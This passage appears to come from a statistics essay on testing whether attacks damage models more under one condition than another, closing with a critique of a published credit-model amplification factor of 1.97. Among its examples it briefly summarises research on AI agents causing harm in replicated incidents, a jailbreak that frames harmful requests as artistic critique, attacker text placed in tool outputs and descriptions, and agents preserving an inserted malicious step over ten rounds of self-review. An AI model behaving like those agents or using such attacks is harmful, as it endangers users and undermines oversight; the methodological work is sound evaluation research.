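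The client can still get useful information when the Fieller set is unbounded. If the set has a lower bound, as with drops of 6 and 1.5, the claim that the ratio is above 1 may be enough for the decision. If the set excludes no values, the difference in drops still has a finite interval, which is −2.0 to 5.0 points for drops of 2.5 and 1. The evaluators can also say how much more data the ratio would need. For a baseline drop of 1.5 points with a standard error of 1, about 1.7 times as much data would make the set finite if the estimate stayed the same, though the upper limit would at first be enormous. Bringing the baseline drop to 4 standard errors from zero would take about seven times as much.

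### Bayesian intervals with an informative prior

Evaluators sometimes know something about the baseline drop before they run the experiment. For example, a company that has tested many similar sign readers knows roughly how much accuracy they lose to noise by day. A Bayesian analysis expresses this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution for the baseline drop before the new data, and combines it with the new measurement. To get a 95% interval for the ratio, the evaluators draw thousands of pairs of drops from the combined distribution, divide each pair, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resulting ratios. *Asymptotic confidence intervals for the difference and the ratio* (2024) includes five intervals for a ratio of two measures of agreement between diagnostic tests and the true diagnosis, and one of the five is of this type.

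In the example with drops of 6 and 1.5, the prior could come from earlier sign readers whose daytime drops averaged 3 points with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the prior and the measurement are both normal, the combined estimate weights each by one over its variance, which gives the prior a weight of 4 and the measurement a weight of 1. The combined baseline drop is (4 × 3 + 1 × 1.5) / 5 = 2.7 points, with a standard deviation of √(1/5), or 0.45. With no prior information about the comparison drop, the interval for the ratio is 1.08 to 3.89, whereas Fieller's method gave no upper limit.

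The upper limit depends largely on the prior. If the earlier sign readers had lost 2 points on average instead of 3, the same new data would give an interval of 1.47 to 6.55. Evaluators should therefore publish the prior and its source, and show how the interval changes under other plausible priors. A flat prior, which treats all drops as equally likely, gives the same interval as the percentile bootstrap, −26 to 35, and has the same faults.

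A Bayesian interval contains the ratio with 95% probability if the prior is right, but it doesn't have 95% coverage for every possible baseline drop. The prior is right only if the new system resembles the earlier ones, so it is wrong for a system that is unusually robust in the reference condition. Suppose a new sign reader truly loses 0.5 points by day and 6 at night. If the test measured exactly those drops, with the same standard errors as before, the prior centered on 3 points would give an interval of 1.16 to 4.32, which excludes the true ratio of 12.

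## Deciding whether one condition is more vulnerable

Evaluators can establish that a perturbation does more damage in one condition than in another without knowing the factor. The drops of 6 and 1.5 points in the previous section, with standard errors of 1.5 and 1, are an example. Their Fieller set has no upper limit, so the factor could be 2 or 200. But the difference in drops is 4.5 points, and its standard error is:

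√(s_C² + s_B² − 2 × s_CB) = √(1.5² + 1²) = 1.80 points

The difference is about 2.5 standard errors from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.0 to 8.0 points. If the true drops were equal, chance would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, 1.3% of the time (p = 0.013).

If the true baseline drop is positive, a ratio above 1 means the same as a difference above 0. Testing the difference requires no division and also works when the baseline drop is zero or negative.

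*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) shows a clear difference between conditions but an unstable ratio. It recreated reported incidents in which AI agents did harm and compared each with a matched control. On 63 of these replications, Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of incident sessions and in 1 of 328 control sessions, a ratio of about 39. One more harmful control session would have halved the ratio to about 20, and one fewer would have made it undefined. In all three cases, the difference is between 11 and 12 percentage points.

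*ASCII Attack* (2026), a study of an attack that presents harmful requests as artistic critique, shows the same contrast between two analyses. In the earlier one, the attack's success rose by 15.4 points on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and by 0.9 points on other models. In the later one, it rose by 26.9 and 14.3 points. The ratio of the two increases fell from 17 to 1.9, while the difference between them fell only from 14.5 to 12.6 points.

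### Significant in one condition, not in the other

Suppose noise lowers a sign-reading program's accuracy by 5 points at night and 2 points by day, each with a standard error of 2. The drops differ by 3 points with a standard error of 2.8, which is well within chance variation (p = 0.29). These results therefore do not show that noise harms the program more at night, even though the night drop is statistically significant (p = 0.01) and the day drop is not (p = 0.32).

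Gelman and Stern (2006) named this mistake in the title of their paper, *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant*. Their point goes beyond the arbitrariness of a 5% threshold. In a later blog post, *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), Gelman compared p-values of 0.2, which most researchers ignore, and 0.005, which many consider very strong evidence. The two results are 1.53 standard errors apart. If they come from two identical experiments, their difference has a standard error √2 times as large as either result's, so it is only about 1.1 standard errors from zero.

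Comparing confidence intervals by eye can cause the opposite mistake. The 95% intervals for the drops of 6 and 1.5 points (3.1 to 8.9 and −0.5 to 3.5) overlap, although the drops differ significantly. Evaluators need to test the difference directly, regardless of the separate results.

### Interaction terms

With individual results, evaluators can test the difference in a regression. Let *noise* be 1 for noisy pictures and 0 for clean ones, and let *night* be 1 for night pictures and 0 for daytime ones. A logistic regression for the sign reader's errors is:

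log-odds of an error = β₀ + β₁ × noise + β₂ × night + β₃ × noise × night

The interaction coefficient β₃ is the logarithm of the ratio of odds ratios. It is zero if noise changes the log-odds equally by day and at night.

This regression tests amplification in log-odds, but the claim may be on a different scale. If each of the original sign reader's four scores came from a separate set of 1,000 photographs, the 7-point difference in drops would be 3.6 standard errors from zero, but β₃ would be only 1.4 standard errors from zero (p = 0.18). An evaluator who planned a claim about extra errors and then ran a standard logistic regression would miss the effect. A linear regression with the same terms, fitted to errors coded 0 and 1, avoids this problem because its β₃ equals the difference in drops. Its standard errors have to allow for unequal variances.

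*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) uses an interaction to test whether moving an attacker's text between tool outputs and tool descriptions affects 13 language models differently. The study fitted one logistic regression in which the move had the same effect on every model and another in which the effect could vary, then compared their fit with a likelihood-ratio test. The test statistic was 1036.4, far too large to attribute to chance, as it would average about 12 if there were no interaction. The result shows that the effect differs between models, but not which location is more dangerous for any particular model.

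A regression on repeated results needs an extra term. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) ran each medical case 20 times, so its regression gave each case its own baseline, called a random intercept. When a condition's outcome rate was 0% or 100%, the likelihood-ratio test still worked but the estimated effect was unstable, so it was again easier to establish that a difference existed than to estimate its size.

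*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) analyzes 20,812 attack attempts with random intercepts for risk domain, source template and target model. A random intercept for the target model lets some models be easier to attack than others, but the analysis still assumes that the factor under study affects them all equally in log-odds. To make a claim about models in general, evaluators should also let that effect vary between models, because otherwise the standard error will usually be too small.

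### What McNemar's test answers

When both conditions contain the same items, McNemar's test compares the two success rates using only the items whose results differ between conditions. If the conditions are equally vulnerable, each difference is equally likely to go in either direction.

In the earlier example, an attack succeeded on 10 of 100 tasks in the first condition and 20 in the second. If the 20 include the original 10, the exact test gives p = 0.002. If the two sets don't overlap, the attack succeeded on 20 tasks only in the second condition and on 10 only in the first, and p is 0.10.

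Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, used the test to check whether compression had damaged a language model. They calculated that ignoring the pairing would make the standard error 2.2 times too large in a typical case, where accuracy is near 50% and about 10% of answers change. With their tests, they could attribute accuracy losses as small as 0.3% to real damage.

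Sehwag and colleagues applied the exact version of the test to attack success in ASPI. This works because the attack success rate is used in place of a drop, so each scenario has one result per condition. The test shows whether a single model is more vulnerable in one condition than in another, but not by what factor. Comparing the increases of two models requires testing an interaction.

With accuracy, each item has four results, clean and perturbed in both conditions. The right calculation subtracts each item's baseline drop from its comparison drop and tests whether the average of these differences is zero. McNemar's test compares only two of the four results, so it can test the wrong thing. Comparing clean with noisy pictures at night tests only whether accuracy drops at night. Comparing noisy pictures by day with noisy pictures at night includes the gap in clean accuracy. For the weaker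 night program, that comparison would show a large difference (90% against 65%) even though accuracy drops by 5 points in both conditions.

AUROC cannot be calculated for a single item. Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, recommends the DeLong test or the bootstrap for comparing two AUROCs, but a difference in drops involves four AUROCs. If the conditions contain different loans and different models, evaluators can calculate a standard error for each drop with DeLong's method and combine the two with the formula at the start of this section.

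### What counts as one observation

Any of these tests can give a p-value that is far too small if the evaluators treat related measurements as independent. *Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection* (2026) compared how much accuracy different detectors of fraudulent text messages lost under attack. It tested three detectors with older architectures and two transformers against three attacks each, then counted the 15 results (nine for older architectures and six for transformers) as independent observations, even though they came from only five detectors.

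For a claim about the two architectures in general, the sample size is five detectors. Even if both transformers were more robust than all three older detectors, a one-sided rank test would give p = 0.10, because there are ten ways to choose two detectors out of five. If the 15 observations were treated as independent, the smallest possible p-value would be 1 in 5,005. The study's finding may be right for these detectors, but it cannot support the general claim.

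The five reasoning models in *ASCII Attack* raise the same problem. The interaction had p < 10⁻⁴² in the earlier analysis, but in the later one the finding is labeled exploratory because only five models represent the group. Thousands more responses from those models would not increase the number of models.

Having few items can also limit the comparison. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested whether post-training changes how a prompt's framing affects a model. Its 1,680 trials came from only 20 items. When the analysis resampled whole items, the interaction between post-training and framing had a p-value of 0.062 for refusals. The planned full study has 480 items.

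*New Report*, which summarizes the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's February 2026 publication on statistical models, AI 800-3, makes a related distinction. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the particular questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is performance on all questions like them. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The same can happen with two operating conditions.

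### The largest of many ratios

An evaluation with four metrics and five attack strengths involves 20 comparisons. If no true difference exists and the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one has a p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Metrics computed from the same responses are correlated, which usually lowers this chance, but it stays well above 5% unless the metrics are almost interchangeable.

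Ratios make the problem worse. For true drops of three standard errors, a single comparison has a 9% chance of showing a false doubling, as calculated earlier. With ten independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false doubling rises to 61%.

Selection exaggerates real effects too. Suppose the true difference is 2 points under each of ten attacks, and every estimate has a standard error of 2 points. The largest of the ten estimates will then average 5.1 points. Choosing results by significance has a similar effect. If a true difference is as large as its standard error, an estimate in the right direction is significant only when it is at least about twice the true difference.

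The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate, here 0.05, by the number of tests, so with 20 tests each needs a p-value below 0.0025. This limits the chance of making any false finding, but keeping the same chance of detecting a real effect as an uncorrected test (for example, 80%) requires about 1.9 times as much data. Holm's method is never less powerful than Bonferroni. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / m, where m is the number of tests, the next with 0.05 / (m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. For p-values of 0.010, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20, only the first is significant under Bonferroni, while the first two are significant under Holm.

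Williams describes a Bayesian alternative. Gelman and others have argued that exact equality is rarely plausible, so researchers should worry less about falsely rejecting it and more about modelling the effects well. A model that treats the 20 differences as related would pull extreme estimates towards the average, which also reduces the exaggeration, whereas Bonferroni and Holm leave the estimates unchanged.

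Evaluators can avoid both problems, with little downside, by fixing one primary metric, attack strength and cut-off in advance. The planned test can then use the full 5% significance level, and its estimate has no selection bias. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* did this by registering its interaction term before the analysis. Evaluators may choose a metric that misses the real effect, so they should still publish the others as exploratory results. Before presenting an exploratory ratio as the main result, they should measure it again on new data.

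### Showing that a condition makes no difference

A non-significant difference doesn't show that two conditions are equally vulnerable. In the example with drops of 5 and 2 points, the true difference could be anywhere from −2.5 to 8.5 points. To support a claim of no amplification, evaluators choose an equivalence margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter in practice. They then test whether the true difference is below the upper margin and whether it is above the lower one. At the 5% level, both tests succeed when the 90% confidence interval lies within the margins.

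With a margin of 2 points, a difference of 0.5 points with a standard error of 0.8 passes, because its 90% interval, −0.8 to 1.8, lies within the margin. With a standard error of 2, the interval for the same difference is −2.8 to 3.8, which extends past the margin in both directions, so the result is inconclusive. If the claim is only that the comparison condition is no worse, the interval just has to stay below the upper margin.

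Evaluators can also show that the ratio c/b is between 0.8 and 1.25 without dividing, by testing whether c − 1.25b is below zero and c − 0.8b is above zero. The estimates must be precise. Even if the two estimated drops are identical, with equal and independent errors, each has to be more than 10.5 standard errors from zero.

Williams recommends a Bayesian version, the region of practical equivalence. If at least 95% of the probability for the true difference lies inside the region, the two systems count as equivalent. If at least 95% lies beyond it on one side, one system is better. Otherwise the analyst cannot decide. According to *Comparing Evaluation Runs*, NVIDIA's evaluation software has a similar rule. It blocks a new model that is significantly worse by more than a set tolerance, and returns "inconclusive" if there are too few paired results.

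The margin should be based on the consequences of an error. For quantities that are hard to interpret, Williams mentions a default of 0.1 standard deviations of the item-by-item differences. For the original sign reader, this default would be about 3.9 percentage points if noise only turns right answers into wrong ones and the day and night photographs are unrelated. A company using this default would dismiss up to 39 extra misread signs per 1,000.

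### Harm over ten rounds of self-review

A study of September 2026 shows why a ratio close to 1 still needs a margin. Wang (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, inserted a malicious step into the plans of AI agents, which then reviewed and revised those plans for ten rounds. AI judges rated the severity of the harm in each round. Across 110 runs with eight models, Wang calculated a per-round amplification ratio, the geometric mean of each round's harm divided by the previous round's. The intermediate rounds cancel out:

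per-round ratio = (harm in round 10 / harm in round 1)^(1/9)

The ratio was about 1.02 to 1.03 on the strongest models. Wang concludes that the agents' self-review preserves the harm without strongly amplifying it. Although this ratio compares rounds rather than operating conditions, interpreting it also requires deciding what counts as no amplification.

Small per-round ratios compound. Over nine steps, 1.02 means 20% more harm and 1.03 means 30% more. If the margin is a doubling between the first round and the last, the per-round limit is 2^(1/9), or 1.08. Wang lists results for six of the models, covering 105 runs:

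| Model | Runs | Per-round ratio | 95% interval | Upper limit over nine steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 | 1.065 | 1.000–1.196 | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20 | 1.032 | 0.999–1.093 | 2.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 18 | 1.023 | 1.000–1.069 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18 | 1.021 | 1.000–1.060 | 1.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 1.015 | 1.000–1.046 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20 | 0.994 | 0.981–1.000 | 1.0 |

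The last column is calculated from the intervals. Four of the six models meet the margin. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Wang's conclusion is uncertain because the data are compatible with a fivefold increase. Its estimate of 1.065 is also weak evidence of amplification, because it is the highest of the six and comes from the fewest runs, and Wang did not correct for multiple comparisons. The severity scale may hide some growth, because Wang gives each malicious goal a minimum severity between 0 and 5, and harm that starts near the top has little room to increase.

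### Official guidance

Miller (2024) observed in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that evaluations are experiments, but that researchers writing about them had largely ignored how other sciences plan and analyse experiments. NIST has since started to fill this gap with AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests published in January 2026. One of the guide's three parts covers the analysis and reporting of results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

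In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, issued its own guide, *Best Practice* (2026). It advises evaluators to define in advance what they are measuring, check whether they have enough items to detect an effect, and record every change to the test and its effect on the results. These practices apply to amplification ratios. But the guide does not cover interpreting results or adversarial testing, so it has no rule for deciding whether an attack does more damage in one condition than in another.

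### A decision procedure

1. Before testing, write down the claim, the primary metric, the attack strength, the equivalence margin and what counts as one observation.
2. Estimate both drops and their standard errors, and check their signs.
3. Calculate the difference in drops with its 95% and 90% intervals. If the claim is on another scale, such as log-odds, do the same on that scale.
4. Compare the intervals with zero and the margin, as in the table below.
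5. If the comparison condition is more vulnerable and the baseline drop is at least about five standard errors from zero, report the ratio with its interval. Otherwise report the difference, and at most a lower limit for the ratio.

The table assumes a margin of 2 points:

| Difference in drops | Standard error | 95% interval | 90% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 1.2 | 4.6 to 9.4 | 5.0 to 9.0 | More vulnerable, by more than the margin |
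| 4.5 | 1.8 | 1.0 to 8.0 | 1.5 to 7.5 | More vulnerable, but perhaps by less than the margin |
| 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 to 2.0 | 0.5 to 1.9 | More vulnerable, but too little to matter |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | −1.1 to 2.1 | −0.8 to 1.8 | No amplification that matters |
| 3.0 | 2.8 | −2.5 to 8.5 | −1.7 to 7.7 | Undecided |

If the result is undecided, evaluators should collect more data or make a more modest claim. Adding data until the result is significant raises the false positive rate, so they should fix the new sample size first and, ideally, analyse the new data separately.

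### What to report

- All four scores, with the numbers of items, runs and trained models behind them
- Both drops with their standard errors, and the covariance if the conditions share items or models
- The difference in drops with its confidence interval, and the test used
- The ratio with its interval or Fieller set, or the reason for leaving it out
- The primary metric and the margin, with the date on which the evaluators fixed them
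- Every other metric, cut-off and attack strength they tried, including those that showed no amplification
- Anything besides the condition that differed between the two tests, such as the model, the attack or the excluded cases
- The result for each item in each run, so that others can repeat the test

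## A worked check of a published factor of 1.97

Baviskar reports the risk amplification factor of 1.97 for credit models without a confidence interval, but the paper gives enough numbers to calculate one and to work out the same ratio for five other measures of damage.

### The study

The data are loans made in 2014 and 2015 through Lending Club, a US online lender. Baviskar called a loan calm if the VIX was below 15 and stressed if it was above 20, and left out the loans in between. Baviskar trained a separate model for each condition on 80% of its loans, using LightGBM, which builds decision trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of those before it. The test used 2,000 of the remaining loans in each condition. The attack changed each loan's details in ten steps, by at most 0.1 per feature.

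| | Calm | Stress |
|---|---|---|
| Loans in the condition | 166,027 | 100,976 |
| Test loans | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Defaults among them | 348 | 364 |
| AUROC without the attack | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| AUROC under attack | 0.9554 | 0.9123 |
| Drop | 0.0446 | 0.0877 |

The numbers of defaults follow from the published default rates of 17.4% and 18.2%. Dividing 0.0877 by 0.0446 gives 1.97.

Baviskar writes that the pattern was consistent across multiple runs, and the evaluation plan includes a check on several random splits of the data. But the paper gives only one value for each score, and doesn't give the number of runs, their individual results or their spread. Baviskar also argues that the effect is larger than the usual noise in such tests, but gives no figure for that noise.

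### How much the choice of test loans matters

A standard error for an AUROC normally requires the individual scores, which the paper doesn't include. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula that needs only the AUROC and the number of cases in each class. With A for the AUROC, D for the number of defaulters and R for the number of repayers:

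SE² = [A(1 − A) + (D − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (R − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (D × R)

Q₁ is the probability that two random defaulters both score above one random repayer, and Q₂ is the probability that one random defaulter scores above two random repayers. Both depend on how the scores are distributed. But Hanley and McNeil tried several distributions and found that the standard error hardly changed, so they suggest the values for exponentially distributed scores:

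Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

For the calm model under attack, A² is 0.9128, Q₁ is 0.9146 and Q₂ is 0.9336. The three terms in the numerator are 0.043, 0.631 and 34.373, which add up to 35.047. Dividing that sum by 348 × 1,652 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.0078. The same steps give 0.0104 for the stress model.

The third term makes up almost all of the numerator and is roughly (Q₂ − A²) / D after the division. The precision therefore depends mainly on the number of defaults. Baviskar chose 2,000 test loans per condition to ensure statistical power, but another 1,000 repaid loans would have made almost no difference to the precision.

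At an AUROC of exactly 1 the formula gives a standard error of zero. Even if the clean scores were 0.99995 and the paper rounded them up, their standard errors would be below 0.0003, so each drop is about as uncertain as the attacked AUROC alone. The two conditions contain different loans and different models, so the covariance is zero. The results are:

- The difference in drops is 0.0431 with a standard error of 0.0130. The 95% confidence interval is 0.018 to 0.069 (p = 0.0009).
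- The Fieller interval for the ratio is 1.32 to 3.14. The quantities in the quadratic are a = 0.001755, h = 0.003911 and k = 0.007273.

The baseline drop is 5.7 standard errors from zero, far enough to report a ratio. The choice of test loans alone does not explain the gap between the two models. The claim that the damage "nearly doubled" is less certain, because the interval for the ratio runs from about a third more damage to about three times as much.

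These intervals assume that an estimated AUROC is roughly normally distributed, but Hanley and McNeil warn that the distribution becomes skewed near 1. Their check first calculates how many independent pairs of one defaulter and one repayer would give the same standard error. The symmetric interval becomes doubtful if the model would be expected to misrank fewer than five of those pairs. Here the expected numbers are about 31 for the calm model and 64 for the stress model.

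The exponential values for Q₁ and Q₂ could still be wrong for attacked scores. In the worst case, the attack leaves each defaulter ranked either below every repayer or above all of them. AUROC is then the share of defaulters ranked above the repayers, and its standard error is √[A(1 − A) / D], or 0.0111 in calm and 0.0148 under stress. Even then, the difference in drops would be 2.3 standard errors from zero (p = 0.02).

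### How much retraining variation the result can absorb

The calculation so far treats the two models as fixed. It supports the claim that this stress model lost more AUROC than this calm model. Baviskar's claim is about models trained in stressed markets in general, but the study includes only one such model.

Let τ be the standard deviation of the drop between models trained in the same way on different samples of loans, and suppose it is the same in both conditions. The variance of the difference in drops is then 0.0130² + 2τ². The difference stops being significant when 1.96 standard errors reach 0.0431, which means a standard error of 0.0220. Solving for τ:

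τ = √[(0.0220² − 0.0130²) / 2] ≈ 0.0125

If retraining changes the AUROC drop by more than about 0.0125 (one standard deviation), the published difference could be chance.

That is 28% of the calm drop and 14% of the stress drop. We can't infer from other systems whether the real figure is higher. Of the networks described earlier, ResNet-50 varied by only about 4% of its drop under pixelation, while BERT varied enormously on swapped sentences, and neither is a set of decision trees.

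Measuring τ correctly requires drawing new training loans for each run. With its default settings, LightGBM uses almost no randomness, so ten runs with ten seeds might produce ten nearly identical models. Baviskar also fixed the seeds and the attack's settings, so if the "multiple runs" repeated the same training on the same loans, they were guaranteed to agree.

### Six ratios from one experiment

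AUROC is one of several measures in the paper. The ratio comes out differently for most of the others:

| Measure | Change in calm | Change under stress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in AUROC | 0.0446 | 0.0877 | 1.97 |
| Drop in accuracy | 40.45 points | 38.15 points | 0.94 |
| Rise in expected loss per loan | $333.91 | $320.05 | 0.96 |
| Rise in missed defaults, "90th percentile" cutoff | 4.3 points | 4.1 points | 0.95 |
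| Rise in missed defaults, "50th percentile" cutoff | 1.4 points | 4.1 points | 2.93 |
| Rise in missed defaults, "95th percentile" cutoff | 4.3 points | 4.7 points | 1.09 |

Three of the six ratios are below 1, and a fourth is close to it. Baviskar emphasizes the other two, 1.97 and 2.93, in both the abstract and the conclusion. The paper also reports the 95th percentile of predicted losses, which changed by 0 in calm markets and by −0.0002 under stress, so its ratio is undefined. The abstract nevertheless lists economic loss and tail risk among the measures that deteriorated substantially more under stress.

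The ratios below 1 show that the doubling is specific to AUROC and one cutoff. None of them shows that calm markets are worse. The accuracy drops differ by 2.3 points with a standard error of about 1.5, which is within chance variation.

AUROC and accuracy disagree because the attack mostly changed the scores of borrowers who repaid. At the middle cutoff, it made the calm model flag 49.9% of these borrowers and the stress model flag 44.3%. Accuracy under attack was 59% for the calm model and 62% for the stress model, well below the roughly 82% a lender would get by predicting that everyone repays. Most defaulters still scored higher than most repayers, so AUROC stayed above 0.9, although the stress model ranked borrowers worse than the calm model did.

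Baviskar calculates expected loss as predicted default probability times the amount at risk times the share lost in a default, averaged over loans. Its rise from $157 to $491 per loan therefore reflects higher predicted default probabilities, not more money lost by the lender. The tripling fits the false alarms much better than the missed defaults to which Baviskar attributes it, because an attack that disguised defaulters as safe borrowers would lower expected loss. The actual cost to the lender would come from the profit on good loans it refused and from the few extra defaults it failed to catch.

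### Five missed defaults against fifteen

The ratio of 2.93 is the largest in the paper. Baviskar describes it as a near-threefold amplification and as the operationally critical finding. Multiplying the published rates by 348 and 364 defaulters turns them back into loans:

| Cutoff | Missed in calm, before and after | Extra | Missed under stress, before and after | Extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "50th percentile" | 3 and 8 | 5 | 6 and 21 | 15 |
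| "90th percentile" | 10 and 25 | 15 | 20 and 35 | 15 |
| "95th percentile" | 15 and 30 | 15 | 27 and 44 | 17 |

Under stress, the attack hid 15 more defaulters at each of the first two cutoffs. The ratio fell from 2.93 at the first cutoff to 0.95 at the second because the corresponding count in calm conditions rose from 5 to 15.

Calculated from whole loans instead of rounded percentages, the first ratio is 2.87. It would be 3.6 if the attack had hidden one fewer defaulter in calm markets, and 2.4 if it had hidden one more. If the attack only turned caught defaults into missed ones, the baseline rise is about 2.3 standard errors from zero, and the Fieller interval for the ratio runs from roughly 1.1 to 22. The two rises differ by 2.7 points (p = 0.03), which is not significant after a Bonferroni correction for even the three cutoffs.

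The cutoffs cannot be percentiles, although the paper labels them that way. Baviskar defines the 90th-percentile cutoff as flagging the riskiest 10% of loans, or 200 of 2,000. That would miss at least 148 of the 348 calm defaulters, a miss rate of at least 42.5%, but the published rate before the attack is 2.9%. Flagging the riskiest half would catch every defaulter if the AUROC is 1, but the table reports 0.9% missed. The published numbers do fit cutoffs of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.95 on the predicted probability of default. At 0.5, for example, the 3 and 6 defaults missed before the attack exactly match the number of errors implied by the clean accuracies of 99.85% and 99.70%.

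Under attack, the figures no longer match. The missed defaults and false alarms at the middle cutoff add up to about 832 errors in calm and 746 under stress, but the published accuracies imply 812 and 769. The two tables probably come from different runs of the attack or from different cutoffs. A discrepancy of about 20 loans would hardly affect a ratio of accuracies, but it could substantially change a ratio that depends on five loans.

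### A perfect score on a hard problem

Nobody can normally predict perfectly which borrowers will default. For *PaMIR*, zypl.ai's benchmark of 19 public credit datasets, Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues (2026) tested two standard models on three tables labelled as coming from Lending Club and got AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.70. They used untuned models and cut the tables to 20,000 rows, but using all the rows raised the averages over the 19 datasets by less than 0.01. For *TabularBench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) trained five kinds of neural network on Lending Club data and got accuracies of 66% to 70% with ordinary training.

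Baviskar attributes the AUROC of 1.0000 to the "high separability of the sampled features" and treats it as a noise-free baseline. A more likely explanation is leakage, meaning that the model received information recorded after the loan was made. Lending Club's public files include columns with such information. *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) excludes one of them, the total amount paid on the loan, because it becomes known at about the same time as the outcome. Accuracies in the high 90s are possible with that column included. *The Challenger* (2025), which also studies Lending Club loans, first removes variables containing information from after the loan was issued.

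The paper on stressed markets doesn't list its features, so we can only infer leakage. The default rates look normal (*The Challenger* has 19.4% for 2014), which makes a fault in the outcome labels less likely and a fault in the features more likely.

Liashkov and colleagues show how complete the effect can be with data from Bondora, a European lender. AUROC was 0.768 with the 46 columns that existed when the borrower applied. Of the 31 further columns they found that were recorded later, only one had an AUROC above 0.95 by itself. But the other 30 together predicted every outcome correctly, so a search for single suspicious columns would have missed nearly all of the leak.

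If the credit models used leaked features, such as records of payments made after the loan was granted, 1.97 would not describe the risk that the paper is about. A loan applicant can misstate their income but can't alter records of payments that haven't happened yet. The models would be recognizing defaults that had already occurred, and the experiment would measure how easily someone could corrupt the bookkeeping. That might also differ between calm and stressed markets, but the difference would have little bearing on lending decisions.

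The perfect clean score also undermines Baviskar's use of the equal AUROCs as a control to show that stressed loans are no harder to predict. When the inputs include the answer, any two sets of loans will look equally easy. Real differences in difficulty would appear only with the leaked columns removed.

### Following a gradient on a staircase

The attack follows the model's gradient, but a set of decision trees has no useful gradient because its prediction stays constant until a feature crosses a split point, then jumps. Baviskar estimates the gradient by adding 0.0001 to a feature and checking whether the prediction changes. *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models* (2022) calls such numerical estimates a common strategy for models without gradients. But on trees the estimate is zero unless the added 0.0001 moves the feature across a split point.

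Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested this on XGBoost, a close relative of LightGBM. Their robustness index is the average accuracy over attack sizes from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations. On a set of phishing links, the index was 0.98 under a finite-difference attack, almost the same as the clean accuracy, and 0.36 under an attack that tries random changes and keeps the harmful ones. Each result comes from a single run. The finite-difference attack lowered accuracy less even though it had more queries (about 980 per link for each attack size, against 150), and giving it up to 200 steps instead of 20 made no difference.

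By that precedent, the attack on the credit models should have had very little effect, but it cut accuracy by about 40 points. Leakage could explain both this drop and the false alarms. Public credit files often include the amount recovered after a default, which is zero for every repaid loan. A tree that separates zero from positive amounts may split extremely close to zero. Adding 0.0001 to a repaid loan's recovery amount would then cross the split and make the loan look like a default, while a defaulter with $500 in recoveries would be far from any split. This is a guess, but removing such columns and repeating the attack would be an easy test.

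Whatever the cause, the size of each drop depends partly on how many loans had a feature value near a split point. That number can differ between two models for reasons unrelated to the market, such as how the data were rounded or how many loans each model was trained on.

The paper doesn't describe the scaling of the features, so the units of the 0.1 limit are unclear. A change of 0.1 to an income is negligible in dollars, but 0.1 standard deviations may be several thousand dollars, and that amount may differ between the two conditions.

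The attack can also produce an impossible loan. Simonetto and colleagues list nine nonlinear relationships among the 28 features in their Lending Club data. For example, a monthly payment has to fit the amount, interest rate and term. They found that, for normally trained models, robustness to attacks that ignore these relationships did not predict robustness to attacks that obey them. Baviskar names feature-constrained attacks as future work.

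### Two markets and two models

Both earlier warnings about separately trained models apply here. Baviskar trained the calm model on about 132,800 loans and the stress model on about 80,800, 39% fewer, and tested each model only on loans from its own condition. The paper's method diagram describes the models as identical, but only their settings were the same.

Two models with nearly equal clean scores can differ greatly in robustness without any change in the market. In *TabularBench*, Simonetto and colleagues trained five networks on the same Lending Club data. The networks had nearly the same clean accuracy, but their accuracies under attack were 0%, 0.4%, 2.4%, 7.9% and 53.6%. Those networks have different designs, so they should differ more than two LightGBM models with the same settings.

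The term "macroeconomic stress" also overstates the second condition. The US was not in recession at any point in 2014 or 2015, so the stressed loans come from a few volatile spells in the stock market, and any claim about crises in general rests on those spells alone. Lending Club loans run for three or five years, so a borrower who took out a loan in a volatile month may have defaulted much later, in a calm one.

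### The case for the result

The AUROC finding is stronger than the other ratios suggest. Its p-value of 0.0009 remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for all six measures in the table. The paper also defines the factor using AUROC, so AUROC is a better choice of primary measure than a cutoff. Because both clean scores are 1.0000, the stress model's range (0.9123 to 1.0000) contains the calm model's (0.9554 to 1.0000), so no change of scale could reverse the order of the losses. The claim that the stress model lost more AUROC is well supported for these two models and this attack.

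Baviskar also compared the explanations for the predictions before and after the attack, using an index that is 1 when they are identical. The index was 0.90 in calm markets and 0.68 under stress, so by this measure the explanations changed about three times as much under stress. This agrees with the AUROC result. But the paper gives no sample size or error for the index, and part of the index is a language model's judgment. It also comes from the same two models, so it can't show whether another pair would behave the same way.

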